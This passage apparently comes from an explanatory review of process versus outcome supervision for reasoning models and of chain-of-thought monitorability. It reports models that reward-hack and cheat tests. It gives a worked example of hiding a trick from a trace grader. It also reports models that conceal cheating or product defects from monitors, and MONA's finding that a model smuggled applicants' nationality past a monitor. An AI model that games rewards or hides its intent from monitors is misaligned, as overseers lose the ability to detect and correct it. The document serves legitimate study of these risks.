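Here the sum runs over the recorded solutions τ, R is a solution's recorded total, and r(τ) is the total the candidate function assigns to that solution. A developer can then fill in the step rewards and run any algorithm that needs them.

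Suppose a task has two steps, and the model chooses A or B in the first and C or D in the second. The total reward is 2 for AC, 1 for AD, 1 for BC and 0 for BD. Choosing B instead of A always lowers the total by 1, and so does choosing D instead of C. We can therefore work out what each choice is worth from the four totals, without grading either step.

The theorem concerns how well the recovered rewards predict the average result of a new policy, which here means a new model. With n recorded solutions and N candidate functions, the error is at most a constant times

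√(H³ × C × log(N/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. C measures how well the data cover what the new model does. For each action in each state, it compares how often the new model takes that action there with how often the recorded solutions do, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new model makes some move in 60% of its solutions and the data contain it in 20%, C is at least 3. Learning from process data depends on C as well. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically, up to factors that are polynomial in the horizon, such as H³, as opposed to exponential ones, such as 2 to the power H.

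This is surprising because errors can cancel. A reward function that scores early steps too high and later ones too low might still fit the totals. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same state. Their beginnings and endings then combine in different ways, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

A language model's solutions rarely reach the same state by different routes, because the state is usually all the text so far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, when they discuss a related training method, that C then measures the coverage of whole solutions. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of 20 steps, C exceeds a million. Process supervision needs the same coverage, so the comparison still holds, but with C this large neither method has a useful guarantee.

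The theorem also applies only to data recorded in advance, whereas R1-Zero learned from responses it wrote during training. It assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome, but human labels do not, since a solution with marked errors can still reach the right answer. The theorem compares two ways of recording the same rewards, while human labels contain information the outcome lacks.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many extra solutions are needed to learn from outcomes alone. When the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, the number increases by a factor of H, the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs roughly 20 times as many solutions. When success requires every step to be right, the number can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. Getting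 within one-eighth of the best possible success rate on 20 steps can then take more than 262,000 solutions, because nearly all of them fail and a failure does not show which step caused it.

That worst case again assumes that one bad step ruins the solution, so it applies at most partly to a model that can correct itself. Backtracking may therefore make learning from outcomes easier, even though it greatly complicates step labels.

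### Step value as a reward

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal PRM, meaning that the best model under those step rewards is also the best model under the outcome reward. The advantage of a step is the step value, which is the policy's probability of reaching the right answer if it continues from just after the step, minus its probability if it continues from just before.

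The trace about multiples of 3 and 5 shows why. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts of 33, 20 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2. The count is 47 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 3. So 53 numbers fail | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 4. "Wait", the 6 must leave both counts | 0.70 | 0.98 | +0.28 |
| 5. The count is 41 | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.02 |

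The step values add up to 0.20, the difference between the final 1.00 and the initial 0.80. Any response to this question that ends in the right answer gets this total, whatever its steps, and any response that ends in a wrong answer gets −0.80. A model can raise its average total only by being right more often. This holds whichever model does the rollouts, though the values of individual steps will differ.

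Rewarding the probabilities themselves does not work. They add up to 4.28 for this trace, but a solution that went straight from the counts in Step 1 to 41 would get only 0.85 + 1.00 = 1.85, so a model trained to maximise the sum would learn to take detours. Math-Shepherd's soft labels are probabilities of this kind, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that using them as rewards can produce a model whose average result falls short of the best by at least a third of the full scale. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Training on step rewards is safe only if, at every point, each action that maximises the total step reward also maximises the outcome, which cannot be determined from a step's score alone.

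Step value solves the problem of dead ends, since a sensible decision to stop raises the chance of success and a pointless one does not. But it measures only how much a step helps, so a false step can score well. Suppose Step 4 had read, "Wait, only 45 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5, so 47 is too high." The correct count is 47. If the false step made the model check its formula and the chance of success rose from 0.70 to 0.90, it would still score +0.20. A true step can also have a negative score. There are 14 multiples of 7 up to 100, but mentioning them after Step 1 might distract the model and lower its chance of success.

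Step value also leaves out the human endorsement that OpenAI wanted, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the method. Even if it were estimated perfectly, without the errors of rollout labelling, it would only spread the outcome reward across the steps. Giving the reward earlier may speed up learning, but it doesn't change the goal.

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan et al., 2025) offers some evidence that step labels add little. Yuan and colleagues derived a PRM from outcome data alone and found that further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. But those labels also come from outcomes, through rollouts, so the experiment does not show that human labels would add nothing.

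### How an answer reward can teach a model to correct itself

In a 2025 blog post, Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University explain how an outcome reward can teach a model to check and revise its work without instructing it to do either. They treat training as meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a general procedure for tackling new problems instead of particular solutions. The procedure chains together skills the model already has, such as attempting a solution, checking it and revising it.

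A chain of attempts helps if the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. For example, a model that is right on 30% of its attempts and always recognises a wrong answer succeeds 51% of the time with two independent attempts and 66% with three. Longer chains end in right answers more often, so training reinforces them and responses get longer. Failed attempts are a normal part of this procedure, so a judge that marked them down would penalise something the model needs to do.

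Setlur and Kumar do not think this happens automatically. With response limits below about 8,000 tokens, a narrow set of problems and a right-or-wrong reward, training mostly makes a model repeat solutions it could already find. In their earlier experiments, rewarding only the final answer rarely enabled a model to solve problems it had failed in many earlier attempts, while rewarding progress at each step helped more. Their account explains how rewarding the final answer can be enough, but does not show that it is always the best choice.

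### Outcome-trained models as judges of steps

Training on answers may also make a model good at finding mistakes in solutions. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning models find the first mistake in each ProcessBench solution. DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 of 83.5, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 83.7. The best of the trained PRMs, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 78.3.

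The comparison is not entirely fair. R1 is far larger than any of the PRMs, its training included worked examples as well as answer rewards, and it reasons at length before giving a verdict. Among small models, the order is reversed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 53.0, about 20 points below Qwen's PRM of the same size.

Feng and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model to solve mathematics problems without any step labels, and tested it during training. Its ability to find mistakes improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often improved earlier. On GSM8K and MATH, its ProcessBench score rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, while its accuracy rose more gradually.

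Within a single model, the ability to judge solutions is also linked to the ability to solve the problems. R1 correctly judged 82% of the ProcessBench solutions to problems it could solve and 69% of those to problems it could not, so such a judge is less reliable on the problems where its user most needs help.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a PRM could pick better answers for QwQ-32B and R1. Each model wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the Chinese contest CNMO 2024. The 72-billion-parameter PRM chose the solution whose worst step scored highest. Across 24 combinations of model, competition and number of solutions, the PRM beat a simple majority vote twice, tied 17 times and lost five times.

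A better judge could have got five more problems right on AIME 2025. Both models found a right answer to 93.3% of its 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but the majority vote and the PRM each chose correctly on only 76.7%. The competitions are small, though, so many of the ties and losses come down to a single problem.

The models did better at judging their own solutions, a method Feng and colleagues call Self-PRM. It beat the majority vote in 13 of the 24 combinations and never did worse. But on hard problems, the models approved far too many wrong solutions. QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions to one CNMO problem, and only two of those were right. R1 accepted 39 of its own, and ten of those were right. Both models also approved solutions to problems they had never solved.

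These results count against training a separate PRM to rank a strong model's answers. Judging answers to choose among them can still help, as it did with Self-PRM.

### Evidence that the reasoning improves too

If answer rewards taught only lucky guessing, the view would be in trouble. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, looked at this directly. A common measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its reasoning is right too:

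CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K)

Here G is the number of responses sampled and D is the number with both sound reasoning and a right answer. If four of ten responses have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning, Pass@5 is 0.98 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems using answer rewards. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one and overtook it as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning. The gains were less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier, and there were none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

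Although the training didn't use a judge of reasoning, measuring the improvement in reasoning required one. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, had it check each trace several times and inspected some of its verdicts by hand. Because this model might still favour traces that resemble its own, they also trained models on traces from different stages of the reinforcement learning, and judged the traces by how well those models did on new problems. The reasoning had improved by this measure too.

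An earlier version of the paper by Wen and colleagues (2025) sets out the mathematics. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. For large groups of responses, the average GRPO scores are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, correct reasoning averages about +1.00 and flawed reasoning about −0.43. As long as α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more common, although nobody has looked at it.

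That holds only on average, however. With the same numbers, about a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of those responses gets the same score, +1.20, as a right answer with sound reasoning. If flawed reasoning leads to the right answer more often than sound reasoning on some kind of problem, β exceeds α there and training reinforces the flaw. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

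The signal also disappears too soon. Once every response to a question has the right answer, they all get a score of zero, so training cannot separate sound reasoning from luck. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model was answering most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its right answers still contained flawed reasoning.

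### The reply: unverifiable tasks and unsound right answers

Critics of the view have two main replies. The first is that an answer reward needs an answer that someone can check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this kind of training as limited to verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and competitive programming. According to DeepSeek's supplement, a language model can reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but this method extends poorly to long-form writing and other open-ended work, where correctness is more subjective. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied more on training with example responses. Ought originally proposed process supervision for similar tasks.

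Step value doesn't help here, because rollouts also have to be scored against a known answer. Only a person or model that judges the content of a step can label it without one. The reply therefore supports the older kind of step label, but only if such judgements are reliable enough to train on.

The other objection applies even where answers are easy to check. Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on final-answer checks was worse at choosing solutions than one trained on their large PRM's verdict on each whole solution. They described right answers reached by wrong reasoning as the main weakness of answer checking, though they suspected that the problem is worse on the MATH dataset than elsewhere. Unsound reasoning may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but it matters a great deal to a student who copies the method, or to an engineer who applies the same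 reasoning to a case where nobody knows the answer. Wen and colleagues themselves suggest that correcting such reasoning may take human feedback or guidance from other models' solutions.

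## The view that reasoning should be read but not rewarded

Many AI safety researchers are wary of rewarding sound reasoning, even though it is a natural remedy for the unsound reasoning that answer rewards can leave in place. They want developers to read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they fear that rewarding the reasoning would make it less useful for this purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) sets out this position. Its 41 authors are from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

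### Why an unrewarded trace may be candid

Developers train a model's final outputs to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking output is weak evidence of what the model is trying to do. When a developer rewards only the final answer, training changes the reasoning trace only in ways that help the model reach a rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the model's activations, the numbers passed between the network's layers, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the result. A trace can therefore contain things that the developer penalises in outputs, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

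OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the reasoning trace to private human thought, which nobody punishes. It adds that training selects the traces that most help the model earn reward, so they should contain reasoning the model actually uses.

The reader is usually another language model, called a monitor, which flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing or will do. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which is how well the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, because even an incomplete trace can reveal a plan. Korbak and colleagues also argue that models must write out some of their reasoning to solve hard problems, though they accept that the harmful part of that reasoning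 might not appear in the text.

### Endorsed reasoning and unshaped reasoning

Process supervision conflicts with monitoring because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, and monitoring depends on reasoning that hasn't been shaped to win endorsement. Suppose a coding model can't solve a problem and writes that it will make the program print the results the tests expect. If a step grader marks that sentence down, the model can raise its score by giving up the trick, or by still using it but leaving out the sentence, which removes the evidence of the misbehaviour.

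Korbak and colleagues note that a developer might reward a reasoning trace for qualities such as brevity, valid steps, a certain style or the absence of offensive content. They say such training might make the trace a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, and they call for research on how much of it a trace can undergo while remaining faithful.

The objection applies to step scores used as a training reward. Using a PRM to choose among finished solutions doesn't change how the model writes, unless the developer later trains on the chosen solutions. The objection is also weaker for step value than for human endorsement, because a model can't raise its total of exact step values by making its steps look good. But a trained PRM must estimate step value from the text, and the model may learn wording that raises the estimate.

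In the paper, Korbak and colleagues accept that rewarding reasoning could sometimes be justified. They say process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, which was Ought's original purpose for it. If it "dramatically improved alignment" with only a small loss of monitorability, developers might decide that the loss was justified. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms would improve alignment substantially, and they warn that an unconditional promise to preserve traces as they are could rule those forms out. They give no threshold for a small loss or a dramatic gain, so developers have a lot of discretion.

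In a forum exchange about training on reasoning, one side treats the reasoning trace as a held-out test, which is good evidence about a model only if nobody has trained the model to pass it. The other side agrees but doubts that a model will reason well in high-stakes situations if its training never included anything close to them.

Leaving the trace ungraded does not fully protect it either. The same weights usually write the trace and the final output, so training the output to look good can change the trace too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* confirms that this happens and describes a second cause. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces safe-looking traces. Korbak and colleagues also worry that answer rewards could eventually lead models away from readable English, because nothing in such training favours readability.

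### Did safety researchers change their minds?

A few years earlier, researchers at the same companies had published arguments for rewarding process. In a 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic contrasted trial and error towards a goal with learning from an expert coach, who corrects the method even when the result doesn't matter. It expected such coaching to address many safety concerns. People would continue to understand the steps, because they would reward only steps that someone could justify to them. A model would get no reward for succeeding by inscrutable means, and graders could penalise steps that involved deception or grabbing resources. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising route to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

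Uesato and colleagues had made a related argument in 2022, that if raters judge single actions instead of their overall satisfaction, a model isn't rewarded for changing what its users will want later. Lightman and colleagues added a commercial argument in 2023. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and companies under pressure to release their most capable model may avoid such methods. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, so the tax was negative.

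In July 2025, a commenter in a forum discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues quoted all three of these sources and asked why process-based training had gone out of fashion. The commenter thought the main reason was that outcome-based reinforcement learning seemed to work better, and there is little point in advocating a method that can't compete. Fears about outcome-based training had also not come true so far. Models still wrote traces that people could follow, and although they often gamed their rewards, they did so fairly openly in the trace. The commenter concluded that if developers abandoned process-based training as soon as the alternative proved useful, they would probably abandon a rule against training on traces just as quickly.

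Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that no such consensus had existed. As he remembered it, many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, because it avoided putting training pressure on the trace. At Google DeepMind, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons. He did not know what had happened at Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there. Another participant similarly remembered that some safety researchers had tried to defend process-based training but most had not, and said that monitorability now had broader support than process-based training ever did.

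These are recollections, but they are compatible with the published record, since a few researchers can publish a case for process supervision without persuading their colleagues. Anthropic's statement is the best evidence for the commenter's version because it gave the position of a whole company, and Shah conceded that Anthropic might have had an earlier line.

Shah also said the question was still open. He had never objected to outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers. He thought the choice mattered much more for long tasks that are hard to evaluate, and he still favoured process-based training, citing MONA, a recent experiment he had worked on. He saw signs that developers would extend outcome rewards to long tasks anyway. But reasoning models had existed for only about a year, and he thought things could still change quickly.

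### Process feedback, outcome feedback and the two together

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, a forum commenter separately argued that process feedback should reduce faithfulness, because it rewards a certain kind of trace whatever the answer is. Outcome feedback should increase faithfulness, because a model gains by using what it has already written to reach the right answer. But outcome feedback should also reduce legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow the trace, since the model may discover strategies people don't know about. Combining the two should harm legibility most, because the model then gains by disguising those strategies. The commenter did not claim to know how the combination affects faithfulness.

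An example with invented numbers shows why the combination is especially concerning. Suppose honest work on a coding task passes the tests 30% of the time and a trick always passes. Passing earns 1 point, and a grader who sees only the trace gives 1 point unless the trace mentions the trick.

| What the model does | Answer reward only | Step score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
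| Uses the trick and writes about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the trick and leaves it out of the trace | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If only the answer is rewarded, the trick increases the model's reward, and the model loses no reward by writing about it, so a monitor has a chance of finding it. If only the steps are scored, the trick earns no more than honest work. If both are rewarded, the model earns the most by using the trick and hiding it. This result depends on the grader noticing the trick only if the trace mentions it. A grader who also read the program might catch it.

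The forum argument is conjecture, except on points that later experiments address. It describes the behaviour each kind of feedback would reward, but a model does not always learn that behaviour. The claim that rewarding answers favours faithful reasoning is especially uncertain, because a model may reach an answer without using the text it wrote first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on checkable answers can raise monitorability, but training on very hard tasks brought negligible gains, and training with longer responses may reduce the gains.

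### What developers say about their own training

OpenAI has the clearest rule. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning process since it released o1-preview. OpenAI hid that model's traces from users mainly to protect the traces from such supervision in the long term, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on them. Korbak and colleagues see the same risk in visible traces, since a company that shows them to the public will want them to look safe. But visible traces would also let users report problems, so the paper doesn't recommend either showing or hiding them.

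Anthropic now has a similar policy, despite its 2023 endorsement of process-oriented learning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. However, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident in which the company exposed traces to the signal that graded the model. Redwood Research says that the error significantly reduces its confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intent to misbehave. Keeping traces out of training therefore also requires software that reliably hides them from the graders.

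GPT-6 Astra poses a harder problem for this view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, even though OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of its reasoning traces took place. Astra tends to write shorter traces, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs, and it is much better at controlling what it writes in them.

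Pachocki gives several reasons why OpenAI can rely on traces less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning out. Leaving the trace unrewarded does not prevent any of this. OpenAI is therefore looking into training that encourages monitorability without giving models a reason to conceal things, which would mean deliberately shaping the trace.

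### Rewarding a trace for how much it reveals

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a trace for being informative about the model's own output. Ordinary training shapes a trace to help produce the answer, so whether it also contains the information a monitor needs is partly luck. In earlier work, rewarding a model whenever a monitor judged it correctly brought only limited and inconsistent gains, and developers cannot label kinds of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. The paper's method needs no step labels and no monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

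The quantity they try to increase is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X). It measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O, beyond what the prompt X already reveals. To estimate it, they have the model write n traces for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) is the probability that the model would write output i after trace k, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after the output's own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because the trace adds no information about the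 output beyond what is in the prompt.

This is very different from grading steps for correctness. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a trace that leads with high certainty to the wrong answer, 47, can earn as much as one that leads to 41. If the output is only a number and all traces lead to 41 with equal certainty, they all earn zero, however clearly they explain the solution.

A model could also raise the reward by inventing a private code, for instance by opening its traces with "Well" before one kind of output and "So" before another. An earlier paper with the same lead authors, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitorability. The new method therefore penalizes giving an old trace a new meaning, by limiting how far the outputs that follow a given trace can depart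 from the original model's. It also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of traces for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to cheat to pass the visible tests and to hide this from a monitor. Another was a customer-support model built on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. It denied that products had defects, and its training documents had described a monitor and the threat of being shut down.

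| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: defects that the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of what got past the monitor. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding solutions to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of the support cases to about 2%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained in the coding test. When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit on changes in output, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

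They also repaired traces that training had made too short. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. A language model scored each trace on how complete and readable it was. The new training recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On the AIME mathematics problems it recovered only 23.6%, so the abstract's claim that the method restores "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong.

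The method also helped with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, which nobody had first made harder to monitor. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a monitor had to predict from part of the trace whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The gains were smaller on two other safety tests.

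This method can improve monitorability in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. The model may reveal what it was already doing, or it may switch to different behaviour that is easier to read. In the coding test, the rise in honest solutions from 11.2% to 48.6% came mainly from replacement. The model wrote more traces of a kind that had led to correct code even before the repair. This is welcome, but it doesn't show that a model that kept cheating would become more open about it.

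Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces after accounting for length. They have not yet shown that the gains last through further training, or that the method can repair a loss of monitorability that arises on its own in a stronger model, as it did in Astra.

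## The view that checks belong between separate calls, actions or finished texts

Some researchers would rather check a model's work when it leaves the model than check the trace written along the way, even if training has made that trace more informative. Work leaves the model when one call ends and a program passes its answer to another call, when an agent acts on the outside world, and when the model outputs a finished text such as a proof. At these points, a grader can reject the work before anything else depends on it, and nobody has to divide a trace into parts.

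### Subtasks in separate calls

A program could split the problem about multiples of 3 and 5 into four separate calls to a model. In the first three, it asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, by 5 and by both. In the fourth, it gives the model those answers (33, 20 and 6) and asks how many of the numbers are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. If the model returns 47, a checker can reject it using only the question and the three figures. The model may have tried several formulas during that call, but nobody has to grade them because they aren't passed to the checker or any later call.

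Ought built working systems of this kind to read research papers. When a final answer was wrong, Reppert and colleagues looked for the call that had failed and redesigned that part of the program. Their program identified the placebo used in a medical trial 65% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline that divided the task less finely. It scored 70% at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, compared with 53% for the baseline.

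A slightly later experiment at Anthropic separates the effect of asking subquestions from the effect of isolating them, which those comparisons don't do. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model from the Claude 1.3 generation answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In one, the model used an ordinary chain of thought. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them within one response. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", it would ask when each band formed and answer 1996 and 2004. In a third version, a separate call answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

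The researchers tested whether the model relied on its written steps by inserting a mistake into one step, having the model rewrite the rest, and checking whether the final answer changed. They also tried to sway the model by having the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
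| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle version is closest to what a reasoning model does now. Writing out subquestions made the answer depend much more on the written steps, but it also made the model even easier to sway. Isolating the subquestions cut the loss to 9.2 points. If a call contains only the question of when a band formed, the user's suggestion isn't there to influence the answer.

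The isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Lost context probably contributed, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without the original question, then repeated them without fixing them. The model had not been trained to decompose questions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how such training would change the trade-off, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models.

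Newer systems let the model choose how to split the task. In recursive language models, a method that Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of MIT introduced in 2025, a long document is stored in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code to inspect the document and makes new calls, to itself or to a smaller model, on the parts that need reading. These calls return their answers as data that the code can use. The method is meant for inputs too long for one call and doesn't include a grader. But a developer could log each call's input and output, and so inspect how the model split the task, as Ought had wanted.

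### A logic solver that decides when to go back

A program can also check a single solution between steps. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model write each step in a fixed form that lists the premises used, any background assumptions, and one new conclusion. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, translates the step into formal logic. A solver called Z3 then tests whether the premises and assumptions could all be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows.

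The program gives each step the score

score = λF + (1 − λ)V

F is 1 if the step draws only on the given premises and acceptable background knowledge, without contradicting itself, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver can't decide, V is a fixed fraction. The weight λ sets the balance between F and V. If λ and the fraction are both 0.5, a well-grounded step that the solver can't decide scores 0.75.

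The program accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise it removes the step, gives the model a description of what went wrong, and has it continue from the last accepted step. The program, rather than the model, controls when to backtrack, as in *Tree of Thoughts*.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy improved slightly for most models, and the share of problems answered correctly with every step verified improved much more. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5% and the verified share from 21.5% to 46.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.8% and the verified share from 9.2% to 32.8%.

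Even with the solver running, GPT-4o-mini reached the right answer through at least one unverified step on about 32% of the problems. One reason is that after two failed attempts at a step, the program keeps the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so later steps can use an unsound conclusion as a premise. Some results also got worse. On a set of tax-law problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%. The gains in verified steps are also less impressive than they look, because the search selects steps using much the same check that measures them.

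Another weakness is that the solver can miss a mistake in an assumption, because it only checks whether the translated conclusion follows from the translated assumptions. Suppose a step about the multiples of 3 and 5 wrongly assumes that the count we want is 33 + 20 − 6 and concludes that it is 47. The solver would pass this step because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Only the check on background knowledge could catch the mistake, and that check also relies on GPT-4o-mini's judgement.

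### Training can defeat a boundary between calls

Separating two calls limits what the second one sees, but if training rewards both for the final result, the first can learn to pass it hidden information. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) showed this with invented loan applications. A model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

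With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. The summaries conveyed nationality to the second call through their tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described a Welsh woman's finances neutrally but wrote that an English woman's margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration.

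The monitor's penalty did not cause the model to hide nationality in its wording. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A checker can therefore read everything that crosses the boundary and still miss what it conveys, even when no grader has pushed the model to conceal anything.

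### Rewarding an action by its forecast worth

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Their method, MONA, is the one Rohin Shah cited when he defended process-based training. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

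where r is the reward and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA instead chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose early actions look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

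Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the developer can check the code only with those tests. The overseer rates thorough tests at 0.9 and trivial tests at 0.8. The code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favors the trivial tests, because their total reward is 1.8 and the thorough tests' total is 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's rating alone, so it favors the thorough tests.

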